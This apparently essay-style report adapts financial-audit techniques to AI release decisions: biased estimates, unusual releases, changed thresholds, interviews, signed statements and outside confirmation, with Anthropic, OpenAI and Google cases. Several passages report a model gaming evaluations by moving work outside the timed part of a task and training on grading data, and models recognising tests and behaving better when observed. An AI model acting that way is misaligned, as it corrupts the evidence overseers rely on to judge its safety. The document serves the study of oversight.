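METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. It relied on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. METR would likely have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had only had Anthropic's original evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, an outside observer, similarly agreed with the release in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) but judged that the decision-making system had broken down.

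A retrospective review would therefore record the Opus 4.6 judgement as correct. It was correct, but that is not very reassuring, because the model turned out to be far enough from the threshold that a poor survey gave the right answer. A board would want to know whether the same survey would have given the right answer near the threshold, and this outcome doesn't show that.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic left the survey answers as they were, though it suspected the numbers would fall if it discussed them with staff. It based its decision mainly on its own daily use of the model, and called the conclusion a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying its safety framework. It conceded that the basis for this judgement was "inherently difficult" to make clear to others. An auditor could not repeat the estimate, and could only ask the officer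 for predictions based on it.

By then Anthropic had also redefined the threshold. A model now crosses it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for instance by doubling the pace. Anthropic said it wanted to detect a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development, and the new test partly addresses METR's objection about acceleration. But in February the company had expected, "with high probability", that near-future models could cross the old threshold. Once a developer retires a threshold, nobody has to report whether such a forecast came true. An auditor should keep applying the old definition for a year or two after any change, much as companies restate last year's figures when they change an accounting method.

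The next published judgement was easier to check. In mid-2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 remained well below the level of the company's human engineers, and that METR's tests were consistent with this. Anthropic was less sure about biology. It called the finding that the model could not help create novel weapons "much less clear" than for earlier models.

### A change to an alarm level

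A second judgement in the Opus 4.6 card concerns how much the model could help an attacker. Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level expertise to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus. Graders then counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained, where a critical failure is an error that would stop the protocol from working. Fewer failures meant the model had been more useful. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning sign. For Opus 4.6, it lowered the threshold to 1.8.

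The average with Opus 4.6 was 6.6 failures, well above both alarm levels. With Opus 4.5 it was 5.6, much closer to the old level than to the new one. If a future model brought the average down to 3, it would have set off the old alarm but not the new one.

Anthropic said that further analysis and expert advice had shown the lower figure to be a better guide to the problems people meet in a real laboratory. That may well be right. An auditor would ask to see the analysis and its date, and ask whether anyone involved had already seen the new results. The IAASB treats a change that new information does not explain as an indicator of bias. Anthropic says it had new information, so the auditor can check whether that information explains the change.

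The trial also shows how noisy such measurements are. Participants had two days with Claude Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 appeared less helpful than Opus 4.5, but Anthropic acknowledged that the shorter time might explain some of the difference.

### Ten misses out of twelve

Suppose that before each launch, Pellworth's head of testing predicts the score an outside team will get on the company's hacking tests six months later. Ten of the first twelve predictions turn out to be too low.

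If the predictions were unbiased and independent of each other, each would be as likely to fall below the later score as above it (ignoring exact matches). Twelve predictions can then miss in 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely patterns. In 66 of them exactly ten predictions are too low, in 12 of them eleven are, and in one all twelve are. The chance of a result at least this lopsided in the dangerous direction is

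(66 + 12 + 1) ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.019,

or about 2%. An auditor would be right to take this seriously. But the calculation makes assumptions that AI estimates often break.

The predictions may not be independent. If Pellworth launched four models and made three predictions about each with the same testing software, a single fault could make all three predictions for a model too low. The auditor would then have only about four independent observations, and even if all four were too low, chance would produce that result 6% of the time.

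The assumption of even odds may also be wrong. People keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, so an honest estimate made at launch is more likely to prove too low than too high. If honest estimates proved too low 70% of the time, a result of ten or more out of twelve would occur about 25% of the time, and Pellworth's record would not be unusual. The auditor therefore needs to know how often other developers' estimates prove too low. No such figure appears to have been published, and collecting one would be among the more useful things a group of auditors could do.

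Testing many developers makes a false positive more likely. If an auditor applied this test to twenty honest developers with unbiased predictions, there would be about a 32% chance that at least one had ten or more low predictions.

Twelve predictions are also too few to catch a moderate bias. If a developer's managers push the estimates down enough that each has a 70% chance of proving too low, instead of the 50% expected without bias, at least ten of the twelve will prove too low only about a quarter of the time. An auditor who waited for that result would usually miss the bias. Large companies may have dozens of significant estimates every year, all in the same currency, while an AI developer may release only a handful of major models, with tests that change each time.

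### Separating bias from measurement error

An estimate can be biased in one direction for years without anyone intending it. In an example from the Opus 4.6 card, one automated task measures how much a model can speed up a piece of software. With Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), the best result was a 190-fold speed-up. With an experimental scaffold, it was 427-fold. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speed-up would take a human expert about 40 hours, so the choice of scaffold determined whether the model's best result was above or below that mark.

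Other errors push scores up. During tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model had moved work outside the timed part of one task and, in another, had trained a forecasting model on the test data used for grading. Anthropic excluded the affected results. It also found a bug that had limited some earlier models to a fifth of the text they could handle at once. It repeated the Opus 4.6 tests, and its conclusions did not change.

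Models that recognise tests create a harder problem. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reported in the Opus 4.6 card that the model could often distinguish an evaluation from real use, even when its output did not mention this. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the developer's estimate of its behaviour in use will be too favourable, which biases the decision towards release even if all the staff are scrupulous.

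Anthropic was also concerned that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it and to analyse the results. The company did not think this posed a significant risk, since it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals, but warned that teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

To tell management bias from measurement error, an auditor could compare cases in which only one of them should be present. If outside testers use their own tools and get the same low score, the method is probably at fault, or the score is right. A low score that only the developer gets is more suspicious. The auditor could also compare models the company intended to release with research models it did not. Pressure from executives should mostly affect the models intended for release, while faulty software should affect both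 groups about equally. Errors that grow as a launch date approaches would also suggest management bias, although hurried staff make more honest mistakes too.

An auditor should give a company credit for choices that go against its interest. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 from different points in its training, including some without safety training, and counted the scores of whichever version did best. A manager trying to keep the scores down would be unlikely to choose this method.

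An honest error becomes bias when managers know about it and leave it alone. Suppose Pellworth's head of testing learns that a new scaffold raises the model's score from 57 to 64, above the company's limit of 60, and schedules the new scaffold for the month after launch. The error was originally due to the limitations of the tools, but the estimate became biased on the day he decided to keep it. An auditor would therefore need the date he first saw the higher score. The natural place to look is the evaluation runs in the release record, including unreported ones.

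### Reviewing the judgements together

The IAASB's instruction to re-evaluate estimates as a whole may matter even more for AI releases than for accounts, because biases in a risk assessment often multiply rather than add up as they did in the earlier example of three costs.

Suppose Pellworth estimates how many attackers per year will succeed because of its new model. It multiplies the yearly number of serious attempts by the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, and by the chance that the model's help then turns an attack that would have failed into one that succeeds.

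| | Reasonable range | Best-supported value | Pellworth's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 500 to 1,500 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 2% to 8% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Chance that the help is decisive | 0.5% to 2% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.5 | 0.09 |

Each choice is inside its range, not at the edge, but together they produce a final estimate less than a fifth of the best-supported one, or roughly one successful attack every eleven years instead of one every two. If three different teams supplied the figures, perhaps nobody at Pellworth has noticed the difference.

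An auditor could mark where each chosen figure falls within its reasonable range, a technique the IAASB suggests for accounting estimates. This works only if the developer records the ranges. Many safety judgements combine several kinds of evidence without numbers. For these, the auditor would have to ask staff which conclusions they found doubtful and count how many of those doubts the company resolved in favour of release.

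### Why years without a catastrophe prove little

The most important risk judgements are about events that should almost never happen. In its sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic put the risk that the model's own actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe at "very low but not negligible". A retrospective review can show almost nothing about whether an estimate like this was accurate.

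If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% per year, the probability of ten years without one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If the chance is 0.01% per year, the probability is about 99.9%. An observer should expect a decade without a catastrophe in either case. Someone who initially thought the two levels of risk equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of about 47.5% after ten years without a catastrophe.

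At a 1% yearly risk, it would take almost 300 years to reach a 95% chance of a catastrophe, and developers replace their models within months. Pooling the experience of many developers would help if their risks were similar and independent, but developers use similar methods and often share blind spots.

A catastrophe would be strong evidence that a low estimate was wrong, because it is about 96 times more likely within ten years at the higher risk level than at the lower. But that evidence would come only after the harm. A manager who understates a rare risk and one who estimates it honestly can both expect to go an entire career without a catastrophe.

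Financial auditors face a milder form of this problem with estimates that take decades to settle, such as the cost of cleaning up a polluted site. The PCAOB's phrase "if any" allows for missing results, and under paragraph 28 of ISA 240 the auditor can use a later re-estimate in place of the outcome. The problem is milder because the final cost of a clean-up is eventually known, whereas a rare risk may never produce an outcome to compare with the estimate.

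### Evidence to use instead of outcomes

The best substitute is probably an independent re-estimate. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* on estimates describes how an auditor can form an expectation using some or all of their own methods, data and assumptions, then compare it with the company's figure. METR's testing did something similar for Opus 4.6. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors of AI developers be able to define their own measures and criteria, not only validate the company's approach. This would matter for an estimate like the staff survey, where the wording of the question was part of the problem.

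The reliability of a re-estimate depends on the reviewers' access and independence. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that let Anthropic veto publication of its review. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything, and METR hopes future agreements will allow only redactions. METR could say publicly that it was reviewing the report, but a veto would have kept the review and its criticisms from readers. Reviewers can also be short of time; the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week to test Opus 4.6 for dangerous help with biology. Testers who use the developer's scaffold will probably reproduce its errors and report that the two estimates agree.

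Auditors can also use events that happen after the date of an estimate to check it. For releases, these events are mostly near misses, which are far more common than disasters. An example is an attacker getting past a safeguard before staff intervene. If Pellworth claims that its safeguards stop 95% of serious attempts, but monitoring finds that 30 out of 200 got through, the safeguards stopped only 85%, which casts doubt on the claim even if no one was harmed. Less dangerous failures are also useful evidence, such as the change in GPT-4o's behaviour that led OpenAI to roll back an update in 2025.

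Near misses can test the part of a risk estimate that covers how often safeguards fail, but somebody still has to judge how often a failure would lead to catastrophe. A developer with poor monitoring can also look safer than one with good monitoring because it finds fewer near misses, so an auditor has to examine the monitoring before comparing the counts.

The easiest improvement would be to write forecasts down before testing. Anthropic did this in a different biology trial for Opus 4.6, with twenty PhD biologists. It registered in advance that it would look for a significant difference between the group with the model and the group with only the internet, and for at least some participants who fully succeeded. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but experts did not broadly judge any single plan as highly creative or likely to succeed. Because Anthropic had named both conditions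 beforehand, nobody could suspect it of adding the second after seeing the scores.

Forecasts also make vague judgements specific enough for a retrospective review to check. METR suggested that future surveys let staff choose "<1%" or enter any percentage. Suppose Pellworth's executives make 20 separate forecasts over two years, each giving a 10% chance that a particular problem will appear within six months of a launch. If those odds are right, about two of the problems should appear. If seven appear, the auditor can calculate that seven or more would appear only about 0.2% of the time if the problems were independent and each had a 10% chance. If the executives had written "unlikely" or "<50%" each time, seven out of 20 would have been consistent with their forecasts.

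Executives may choose easy questions if they know someone will score their forecasts. The auditor should therefore choose most of the questions, including some for which the company would rather not give a probability, such as whether an outside team will break a particular safeguard before the next launch.

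## Evidence from stated reasons: unusual transactions and unusual releases

An auditor can ask for the reason behind an odd decision as soon as they discover it, but has to wait months to score a forecast. Financial auditors must ask about every significant unusual transaction they identify, then look for evidence that supports or contradicts the answer.

For a release, the most revealing decision is often what to call it, because the label can settle which reviews the model needs.

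### How auditors examine an unusual transaction

Suppose a company is £2 million short of its profit target in late December. On 30 December it sells a warehouse, recorded in its books at £5 million, for £8 million. The buyer is a firm owned by the finance director's brother. The company records a £3 million profit, and on 12 January it buys the warehouse back for £8.1 million. The finance director says the company sold the warehouse because it had no use for the space.

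Paragraphs .66 to .67A of the PCAOB's AS 2401 take the auditor through roughly these steps:

1. Find the transaction. Board minutes, interviews and journal-entry testing can all bring it to light.
2. Read the documents and check that they fit the explanation. A buy-back clause in the sale contract would not fit a company that had no use for the space.
3. Check that the people whose approval the company's own policies require actually gave it.
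4. Judge whether the other party can afford any debts or guarantees it has taken on. The brother's firm may have no money except a loan from the company.
5. Decide whether the business purpose, or the lack of one, suggests fraud.
6. Check that the accounts treat the transaction properly and tell readers what they need to know about it.

Paragraph 52 of the IAASB's ISA 240 is shorter, but it also requires the auditor to evaluate the "business rationale (or the lack thereof)".

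For the fifth step, the PCAOB lists nine matters to consider, and the warehouse sale raises several of them. The buyer is a related party, meaning its ties to the company are close enough to influence the terms. The two sides reversed the deal soon after the year end, so it had little economic substance. The sale also let the company meet a target it would otherwise have missed. If the finance director asked many questions about how to record the sale and none about who would use the building, that would be a further sign, because it would show more concern for the accounting treatment than for the deal.

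None of this proves fraud, because companies can have honest reasons for selling property to their managers' relatives or for changing their minds. The PCAOB tells auditors not to assume that managers are dishonest, and the same rule should apply to executives who release AI models.

### Nine questions about a release

The table below proposes a question about releases for each of the PCAOB's nine matters.

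| Matter to consider in a transaction | Question about a release |
|---|---|
| The form is overly complex | Does the model reach users through several companies or access schemes when one would do? |
| It involves related parties outside the group's accounts | Does early access go to an investor or joint venture that the developer's release gates do not cover? |
| It involves related parties that the auditor did not know about | Did reviewers know about every partner with access, and about its ties to the developer? |
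| The other party could not support the deal without help | Can the partner run the safeguards that the developer expects it to run? |
| It lacks substance, alone or as part of a linked series | Does the label change who can use the model or what it can do? Do several small releases add up to a large one? |
| A party that is not formally related gets terms that an independent one might not | Did a partner get earlier access or weaker safeguards than a similar customer could have got? |
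| It enables the company to meet financial targets | Did the classification save a launch date, or avoid a safeguard that was not ready? |
| Managers emphasise the accounting treatment over the substance | Did staff put more work into the release's category than into its risks? |
| Managers have discussed it with the board or a committee | Did the board's safety committee hear the classification and the reason before launch? |

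A "yes" to the last question is reassuring. The IAASB makes the same point by treating it as a warning sign when managers have not told the board and the documentation is thin.

The question about financial strength applies least well to AI releases, because most public releases don't depend on anyone's ability to pay. The idea of a deal that is soon reversed also changes, because a company can't take back what users have already learned from a model the way it can buy back a warehouse. The closest equivalent is a temporary label or waiver that lasts just long enough to get the model past a review.

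The question about targets is probably the most useful, because an auditor can answer much of it without guessing at motives. The auditor writes down what the company would have had to do under the other label. If the requirements would have been the same, the choice of label hardly matters.

### Releases labelled "experimental" or "preview"

*Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), published on 25 March 2025, announced what it called Google's "most intelligent AI model" and described the first version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as experimental. Google published no model card (its name for a system card) at launch. According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on major public releases more powerful than existing models.

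In early April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained that the company released experimental models in a limited way, gathered feedback, improved them, and published a model card at the production launch, according to TIME. She said Google had already run safety tests. The critics' best-known reply came in August, when 63 British parliamentarians signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). The letter says that a model open to anyone on the internet "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". Google maintained that it was fulfilling its commitments.

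An auditor would split Google's reason into claims that other evidence can test.

- **Access was limited.** This fits the evidence badly. Days before Doshi spoke, Google had opened the model to all its free users, who numbered hundreds of millions.
- **Google had already run safety tests.** On 28 April it published 17 pages on specific evaluations, which had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The dates of the test runs would show which of them came before the launch. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, received this one only after its release.
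- **Feedback would improve the model before production.** A list of the changes between the experimental and production versions would show whether it did.

The label therefore seems to describe poorly who could use the model. It delayed a publication, but the public evidence does not show that anyone at Google skipped an internal review, so it does not show management override. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes the company's practice as publishing one detailed technical report for each model family, after general availability. If Google had treated earlier experimental models the same way, the delay was normal for the company. The card dates from after the dispute began, so an auditor would want earlier evidence of this practice. The passages that the parliamentarians quoted from Google's 2024 commitments set no deadline for publishing.

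The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model. If Google had already adopted that definition, calling the model "experimental" would not have affected whether its release counted as deployment.

A preview can also have a reason that someone outside the company can confirm. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a limited preview in 2026 because the White House had asked for a staggered release, reportedly over cybersecurity. An auditor could ask to see the request and compare it with the list of customers who had access.

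### Versions classed as too minor for review

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that OpenAI justified this by saying GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since the company's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. Some of the criticism was mild. Reece (2025), an OpenAI customer, did not want to overreact but found the missing system card "a little concerning".

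Whether the stated reason holds depends on which model GPT-4.1 is compared with. On its launch page, OpenAI reported that paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to those of the older GPT-4o 80% of the time. GPT-4.1 could be a large improvement on GPT-4o and still fall short of o3. An auditor would want to know whether OpenAI makes the same comparison for every release or picks whichever comparison makes a report unnecessary.

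The auditor could start by using public sources to list every OpenAI release with its label, the model OpenAI compared it with, and whether a system card came out the same day. For example, OpenAI called GPT-5.4 a "frontier model" in its March 2026 release notes, and later said that two smaller GPT-5.6 models did not advance the frontier. One odd classification would mean little, but repeated changes of comparison model that suited OpenAI would be worth investigating.

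Another problem is that the reason concerns capability, and a less capable model can have weaker safeguards. When GPT-4.1 later reached ChatGPT, VentureBeat reported that it scored 0.23 on an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. o3, one of the models OpenAI had cited to explain why GPT-4.1 needed no report, did better on that test. GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on jailbreak prompts that people had written. An auditor should therefore ask for evidence on safeguards before accepting "not a frontier model" as a reason to skip a review.

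### Early access for partners and staff

A model may be in use before its official launch date. According to the programmer Simon Willison, GPT-4.1 was available under a codename on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, for two weeks before its official launch. A codename has an innocent purpose, since people judge a model more fairly when they don't know who made it. But an auditor who checked only that reviews were complete by launch day would be using a date two weeks too late.

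The auditor needs to take more care over a partner's access when the partner is also an investor, as in the dispute over Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. The auditor can ask whether an unconnected customer of similar size could have had the same model on the same day with the same safeguards. If not, the developer should be able to explain the difference, for example by showing that the partner has security staff whom other customers lack.

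Wide internal use is harder to examine because there is no contract, no customer and often no announcement. Executives will usually say the model is being tested. That explanation fits if 50 employees run experiments and write up the results, but not if 3,000 engineers use the model every day to write the company's products. Serving logs can show how many staff used the model, and their managers can say what they used it for.

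### Rules that change just before a launch

A developer can also change the rule instead of the release. Anthropic (2023) publishes a dated log of changes to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. On 14 May 2025 it made what it called a "minor revision" to a footnote about its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop people stealing a model. The standard had explicitly excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. The new footnote excluded all "sophisticated insiders", including employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process a model's weights. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that ASL-3 protections were in place.

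Anthropic justified the change by saying that theft of the model contributed little to the risks the standard was meant to address. It also said it had applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, without being sure the model needed a standard that high. Critics replied that the exemption might cover a large share of the technical staff, that outside hackers often work through an employee's account, and that the timing suggested the company could not meet the old standard.

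The auditor could settle much of this by testing Anthropic's security as it stood on 13 May against the old footnote. If it passed, the launch did not depend on the change. If it failed, the change allowed Anthropic to say that it met its own standard, and the auditor would need to know who proposed the new wording and when. Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic's security met the old wording.

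Even a failure would establish override only if managers had evaded or misled the people who had to approve the amendment. A company may amend its own framework, and Anthropic published this amendment with the changes marked. The PCAOB's sixth step is still relevant because readers need to know that a claim to meet ASL-3 rests on a week-old definition.

In a similar case, on 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for models that could help create novel chemical or biological weapons, two days before it released Claude Opus 4.8. The earlier wording concerned significant help to people trying to make such weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, to meet the threshold a model now has to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" of world-leading specialists.

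In the log, Anthropic wrote that the update "revises" the threshold to track the threat better. In the Opus 4.8 card, it called the same change a clarification and argued that its reasons for placing earlier models below the old threshold also applied to the new one. Critics answered that the new threshold is harder to reach, because a model could help a weapons team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, noted that Anthropic alone had decided the change was only a clarification.

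The second step for an unusual transaction is to check the documents against the explanation. An auditor doing this would notice the mismatch between "revises" and "clarification" within minutes. To find out whether the mismatch mattered, the auditor would apply the old wording to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model concludes that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. That supports Anthropic's position if the stronger model was clearly below the old threshold. However, Opus 4.8 did better than the stronger model on two chemical and biological tests, and Anthropic discounted those results, so an auditor would examine them first.

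The auditor would also ask what Anthropic stood to gain. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the February 2026 version of the policy committed the company to at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors did. If that commitment still applied in May and Opus 4.8 already had those protections, crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to do little more.

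The log shows that three versions took effect in the 497 days from 15 October 2024 up to 24 February 2026, so a launch on a random day would have had about a 5% chance of falling within eight days after a change. In the following three months the policy changed about every 30 days, so the chance of a random launch falling within two days after a change was about 10%. Neither coincidence is very surprising, especially since Anthropic launched several models in the first period. Staff are also most likely to notice that a rule is unclear when they are preparing a launch. In a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, OpenAI called its own framework's wording "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). The timing is a good reason to ask for an explanation, but it is weak evidence about what the explanation will be.

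### The missing baseline

All of this assumes that the auditor can recognise an unusual release. An auditor can learn what a normal sale looks like from a wholesaler's 20,000 sales a year, but can learn almost nothing about what a normal release looks like from a developer's five major releases.

Suppose an auditor compares a developer's sixth major release with the first five on six measures, such as the number of users on the first day and the time between the last test and the launch. If the six releases are equally ordinary, the newest has a one in six chance of being the most extreme on any one measure. If the measures are independent, the chance that it is the most extreme on at least one of them is

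1 − (5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.67.

Two-thirds of ordinary sixth releases would therefore stand out in some way. For the wholesaler's latest sale, the same calculation gives about 0.03%. The developer's real figure is higher than two-thirds, because each major model tends to be more capable than the last, so nearly all of them would stand out on a measure of capability.

Including other developers' releases would enlarge the sample, but it could also make a bad practice look normal. Late safety reports were not unusual in the industry in 2025. Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after the launch. OpenAI's safety report on its Deep Research tool, earlier that year, also came 22 days late, and as of late August xAI had published none for Grok 4, which it had released in July.

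Developers do make many small changes, such as repairs, configuration updates and new versions of existing models, and an auditor can learn what those normally look like. So it seems more practical to define a routine release in writing and require a reason for everything else. The law already makes a similar distinction. The opening summary of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) describes an existing duty to publish information about training data before releasing a new AI system or "a substantial modification" to an old one.

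### A routine release at Pellworth

Suppose the last model to go through Pellworth's full review scored 48 on the hacking tests, and a score of 60 triggers extra safeguards. The board's safety committee decides that a later release is routine only if it meets four conditions.

- Its score is no more than 3 points above that of the last fully reviewed model.
- Its safeguards and settings are the same or stricter.
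- It gives access to no more than 200 new people, counting every trial of the same model together.
- Pellworth has not changed any threshold or definition that applies to it in the previous 60 days.

Any other release needs the full form and a written reason before launch. In an emergency, engineers can act first and write the reason within two days.

| Release | Routine? |
|---|---|
| A repaired version that scores 49, for the same users | Yes |
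| A new model that scores 64, which an engineer has labelled a minor update | No, because the score is 16 points higher |
| A "technical trial" for 40,000 employees of a customer | No, because far more than 200 people gain access |
| A simpler safety filter, installed on a Sunday after the usual one crashes | No, although the engineers had a good reason |

The auditor can tell from the test results and serving logs whether the release met the conditions, and no longer has to decide whether a score of 64 is unusual for a company like Pellworth. If the release did not meet the conditions and the form is missing, someone has bypassed the gate, by mistake or on purpose.

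If the first condition compared each version with the one before it, five updates of 3 points each would take the score from 48 to 63 without a full review. Pellworth instead compares each version with the last fully reviewed model, so the second update, at 54, fails. Pellworth also counts all trials together, which stops a manager from dividing 600 users into three trials of 200. Such a split would resemble the linked series of deals in the PCAOB's list.

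These numbers are guesses, and Pellworth should test them on its past releases before adopting them. If 190 of the last 200 changes count as routine, an auditor can closely read the reasons given for the other ten. If only 80 do, staff will have to write 120 reasons and will probably paste the same sentence into most of them.

The auditor cannot tell from a written definition whether a reason is honest. "A competitor has already released the same abilities" may be the chief executive's real view, a convenient excuse, or both. Executives could also write the definition so loosely that every release counts as routine, so the committee should be responsible for it and the auditor should report how many releases it exempts. The reasons will become more useful as they accumulate, because after three years the auditor could count how many "temporary" trials ended on the date stated on the form.

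## Evidence from people: questions, signed statements and outside confirmation

The executive who writes the reason on a release form often has the most to gain if the auditor believes it. Financial auditors face the same problem with managers, so they also question other people, have managers sign written statements confirming what they said, and write directly to outsiders who know the facts. These procedures don't require a ledger, so they need less change than journal-entry testing to work for AI releases, but they do require people who are willing and free to answer.

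### Asking several people the same question

Under paragraphs 32 to 34 of ISA 240, auditors must ask managers, board members, internal auditors and other staff about any fraud they know of or suspect. The IAASB says managers' answers may reveal fraud by employees but are "unlikely to provide useful information" about fraud by the managers themselves. Better sources include staff at different levels of authority, the people who process unusual transactions, and the company's own lawyers. If answers conflict, even between two managers, paragraph 21 requires the auditor to investigate.

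For a release, the auditor would separately interview the evaluators who ran the tests, the reviewers who gave advice, the engineer who deployed the model and the executive who made the release decision, because a junior evaluator is unlikely to contradict the head of testing in front of him. The auditor should also pick the evaluators from the test logs instead of accepting a list from the company. The IAASB cites obstructed access to certain employees as a possible sign that managers are concealing fraud.

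Suppose the auditor asks four people at Pellworth how many times staff ran the hacking tests. The head of testing says once. An evaluator remembers four or five runs, with higher scores at first. A reviewer and the chief executive both say they saw a single score of 57, which fits either account. The evaluator may only be remembering practice runs, so the auditor can't yet tell who is right, but the conflict is a reason to ask for the computing records from that week. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, once made a similar cross-check with a company lawyer.

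Interviews can also bring out what a written answer omits. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026) describes a complaint by twenty House Democrats about a reply that OpenAI sent to an earlier letter in August. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers write that months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI's reply did not mention the warnings. Whether that was evasive depends on what the lawmakers had asked, but an auditor who had interviewed the two employees would have known to ask the executives about the warnings.

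Agreement between witnesses is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because people who are colluding will give the same answer, and so will honest people who heard the same wrong account at the same meeting. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

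Documents need similar follow-up. Under paragraph 22, auditors must investigate if something makes them doubt a document. The IAASB's examples include duplicated serial numbers, a change from the authorised signatory, and a file last edited after it was supposedly completed. A check for duplicates would have caught the Pellworth engineer who reused last year's form number for a new model. An edit date is weaker evidence because resaving the file can change it.

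### Tests the company does not expect

Managers who know which releases the auditor will examine can keep those releases free of problems, so paragraph 43 of ISA 240 requires some unpredictability in the nature, timing and extent of the tests.

Suppose a developer makes 20 releases a year, most of them small, and the auditor has time for four. If the auditor always takes the four largest, a manager can override the gate for any of the others without much worry. If the auditor instead draws four at random once the year is over, and a manager has overridden the gate for three of the 20, the chance of drawing at least one of the three is

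1 − (17 × 16 × 15 × 14) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) ≈ 0.51.

A random sample may leave out the most dangerous model, and even if it includes a release where management overrode the controls, the auditor still has to recognise the override. It seems better to examine every major release and make only the selection of smaller ones unpredictable. For major releases, the auditor can vary the method, perhaps by repeating one evaluation or asking to meet a particular evaluator that afternoon. A week's notice gives the company enough time to brief staff on what to say, but not to change a log held by someone outside the company.

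### What an executive's signature adds

Paragraph 63 of ISA 240 requires written representations, which are signed statements from managers to the auditor. In them, managers acknowledge responsibility for controls against fraud and state that they have told the auditor about any fraud they know of or suspect, including allegations from employees, former employees and regulators. According to the PCAOB's *AI 28 ARM Amendment*, American auditors must also get a statement about the availability of all financial records, with no exception for small amounts. An archived PCAOB standard describes representations as evidence but "not a substitute" for other audit procedures.

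A statement for a release could list:

- every objection to the release from staff, reviewers or outside evaluators, with the company's response
- every departure from the safety framework, including waivers and emergency changes
- every evaluation run on the model, reported or not
- every outside party that had access before launch

A signed statement can still be false, but an executive who leaves out an objection can no longer claim that nobody asked. Pellworth's review group gave written advice to delay by six weeks. If the chief executive then signed a statement that there were no objections, the board's safety committee could compare it with that advice.

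The wording matters because if the statement covered only "material unresolved objections", the chief executive could sign it in good conscience after deciding that the objection was minor or that his own decision had resolved it. An executive can also avoid learning about objections, so the statement should name the people he asked before signing, and the head of testing should sign separately for the evaluation runs. The auditor should not collect signatures from junior engineers for decisions their superiors made, since that would mostly help the superiors shift the blame.

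A signed statement deters lying only if signing a false one has consequences. American securities rules forbid directors and officers of listed companies to mislead their auditors, but an executive who signed a false statement for a voluntary AI audit might face no serious penalty. Under PCAOB standards, refusing to sign also has a consequence, because the auditor then cannot give an unqualified (clean) opinion. A developer's board could similarly treat an audit without the statement as incomplete, and make a false statement grounds for dismissal. Neither measure would help much if the chief executive controls the board.

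### Confirming facts with outsiders

A financial auditor who wants to know how much cash a company has can ask its bank. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), evidence from a knowledgeable outside source is generally more reliable than evidence only from inside the company. The auditor chooses what to confirm and exchanges the request and answer directly with the source. If the answer goes to the company instead, the auditor asks the source to resend it directly to the auditor. The auditor treats a purely oral answer as no response.

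The outside evaluators who tested the model are the obvious people to ask about a release. The auditor would ask what they tested, when, on which version, with which safeguards switched on, and what they concluded. The auditor would also ask what access the evaluators requested and did not get.

The PCAOB notes that a blank confirmation form, which leaves the other party to fill in the facts, may give better evidence than a form that states the company's figure and asks for agreement. Blank forms take more effort to complete and may get fewer replies. That is a problem when an auditor writes to 500 customers, but an AI developer probably has only a handful of outside evaluators, so the auditor can telephone any who are slow to reply.

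Suppose Pellworth's system card states that an outside laboratory tested the model and found no serious problems. On a blank form from the auditor, the laboratory writes that it had two days with a version from three weeks before launch, that it never saw the model without its safeguards, and that it could not rule out that the model would seriously help attackers. The system card might still be defensible, since a laboratory with two days may well find nothing serious, but the board would read the sentence quite differently if it had the form. If the auditor had instead shown the laboratory Pellworth's sentence and asked whether it was accurate, a busy employee might have ticked "yes".

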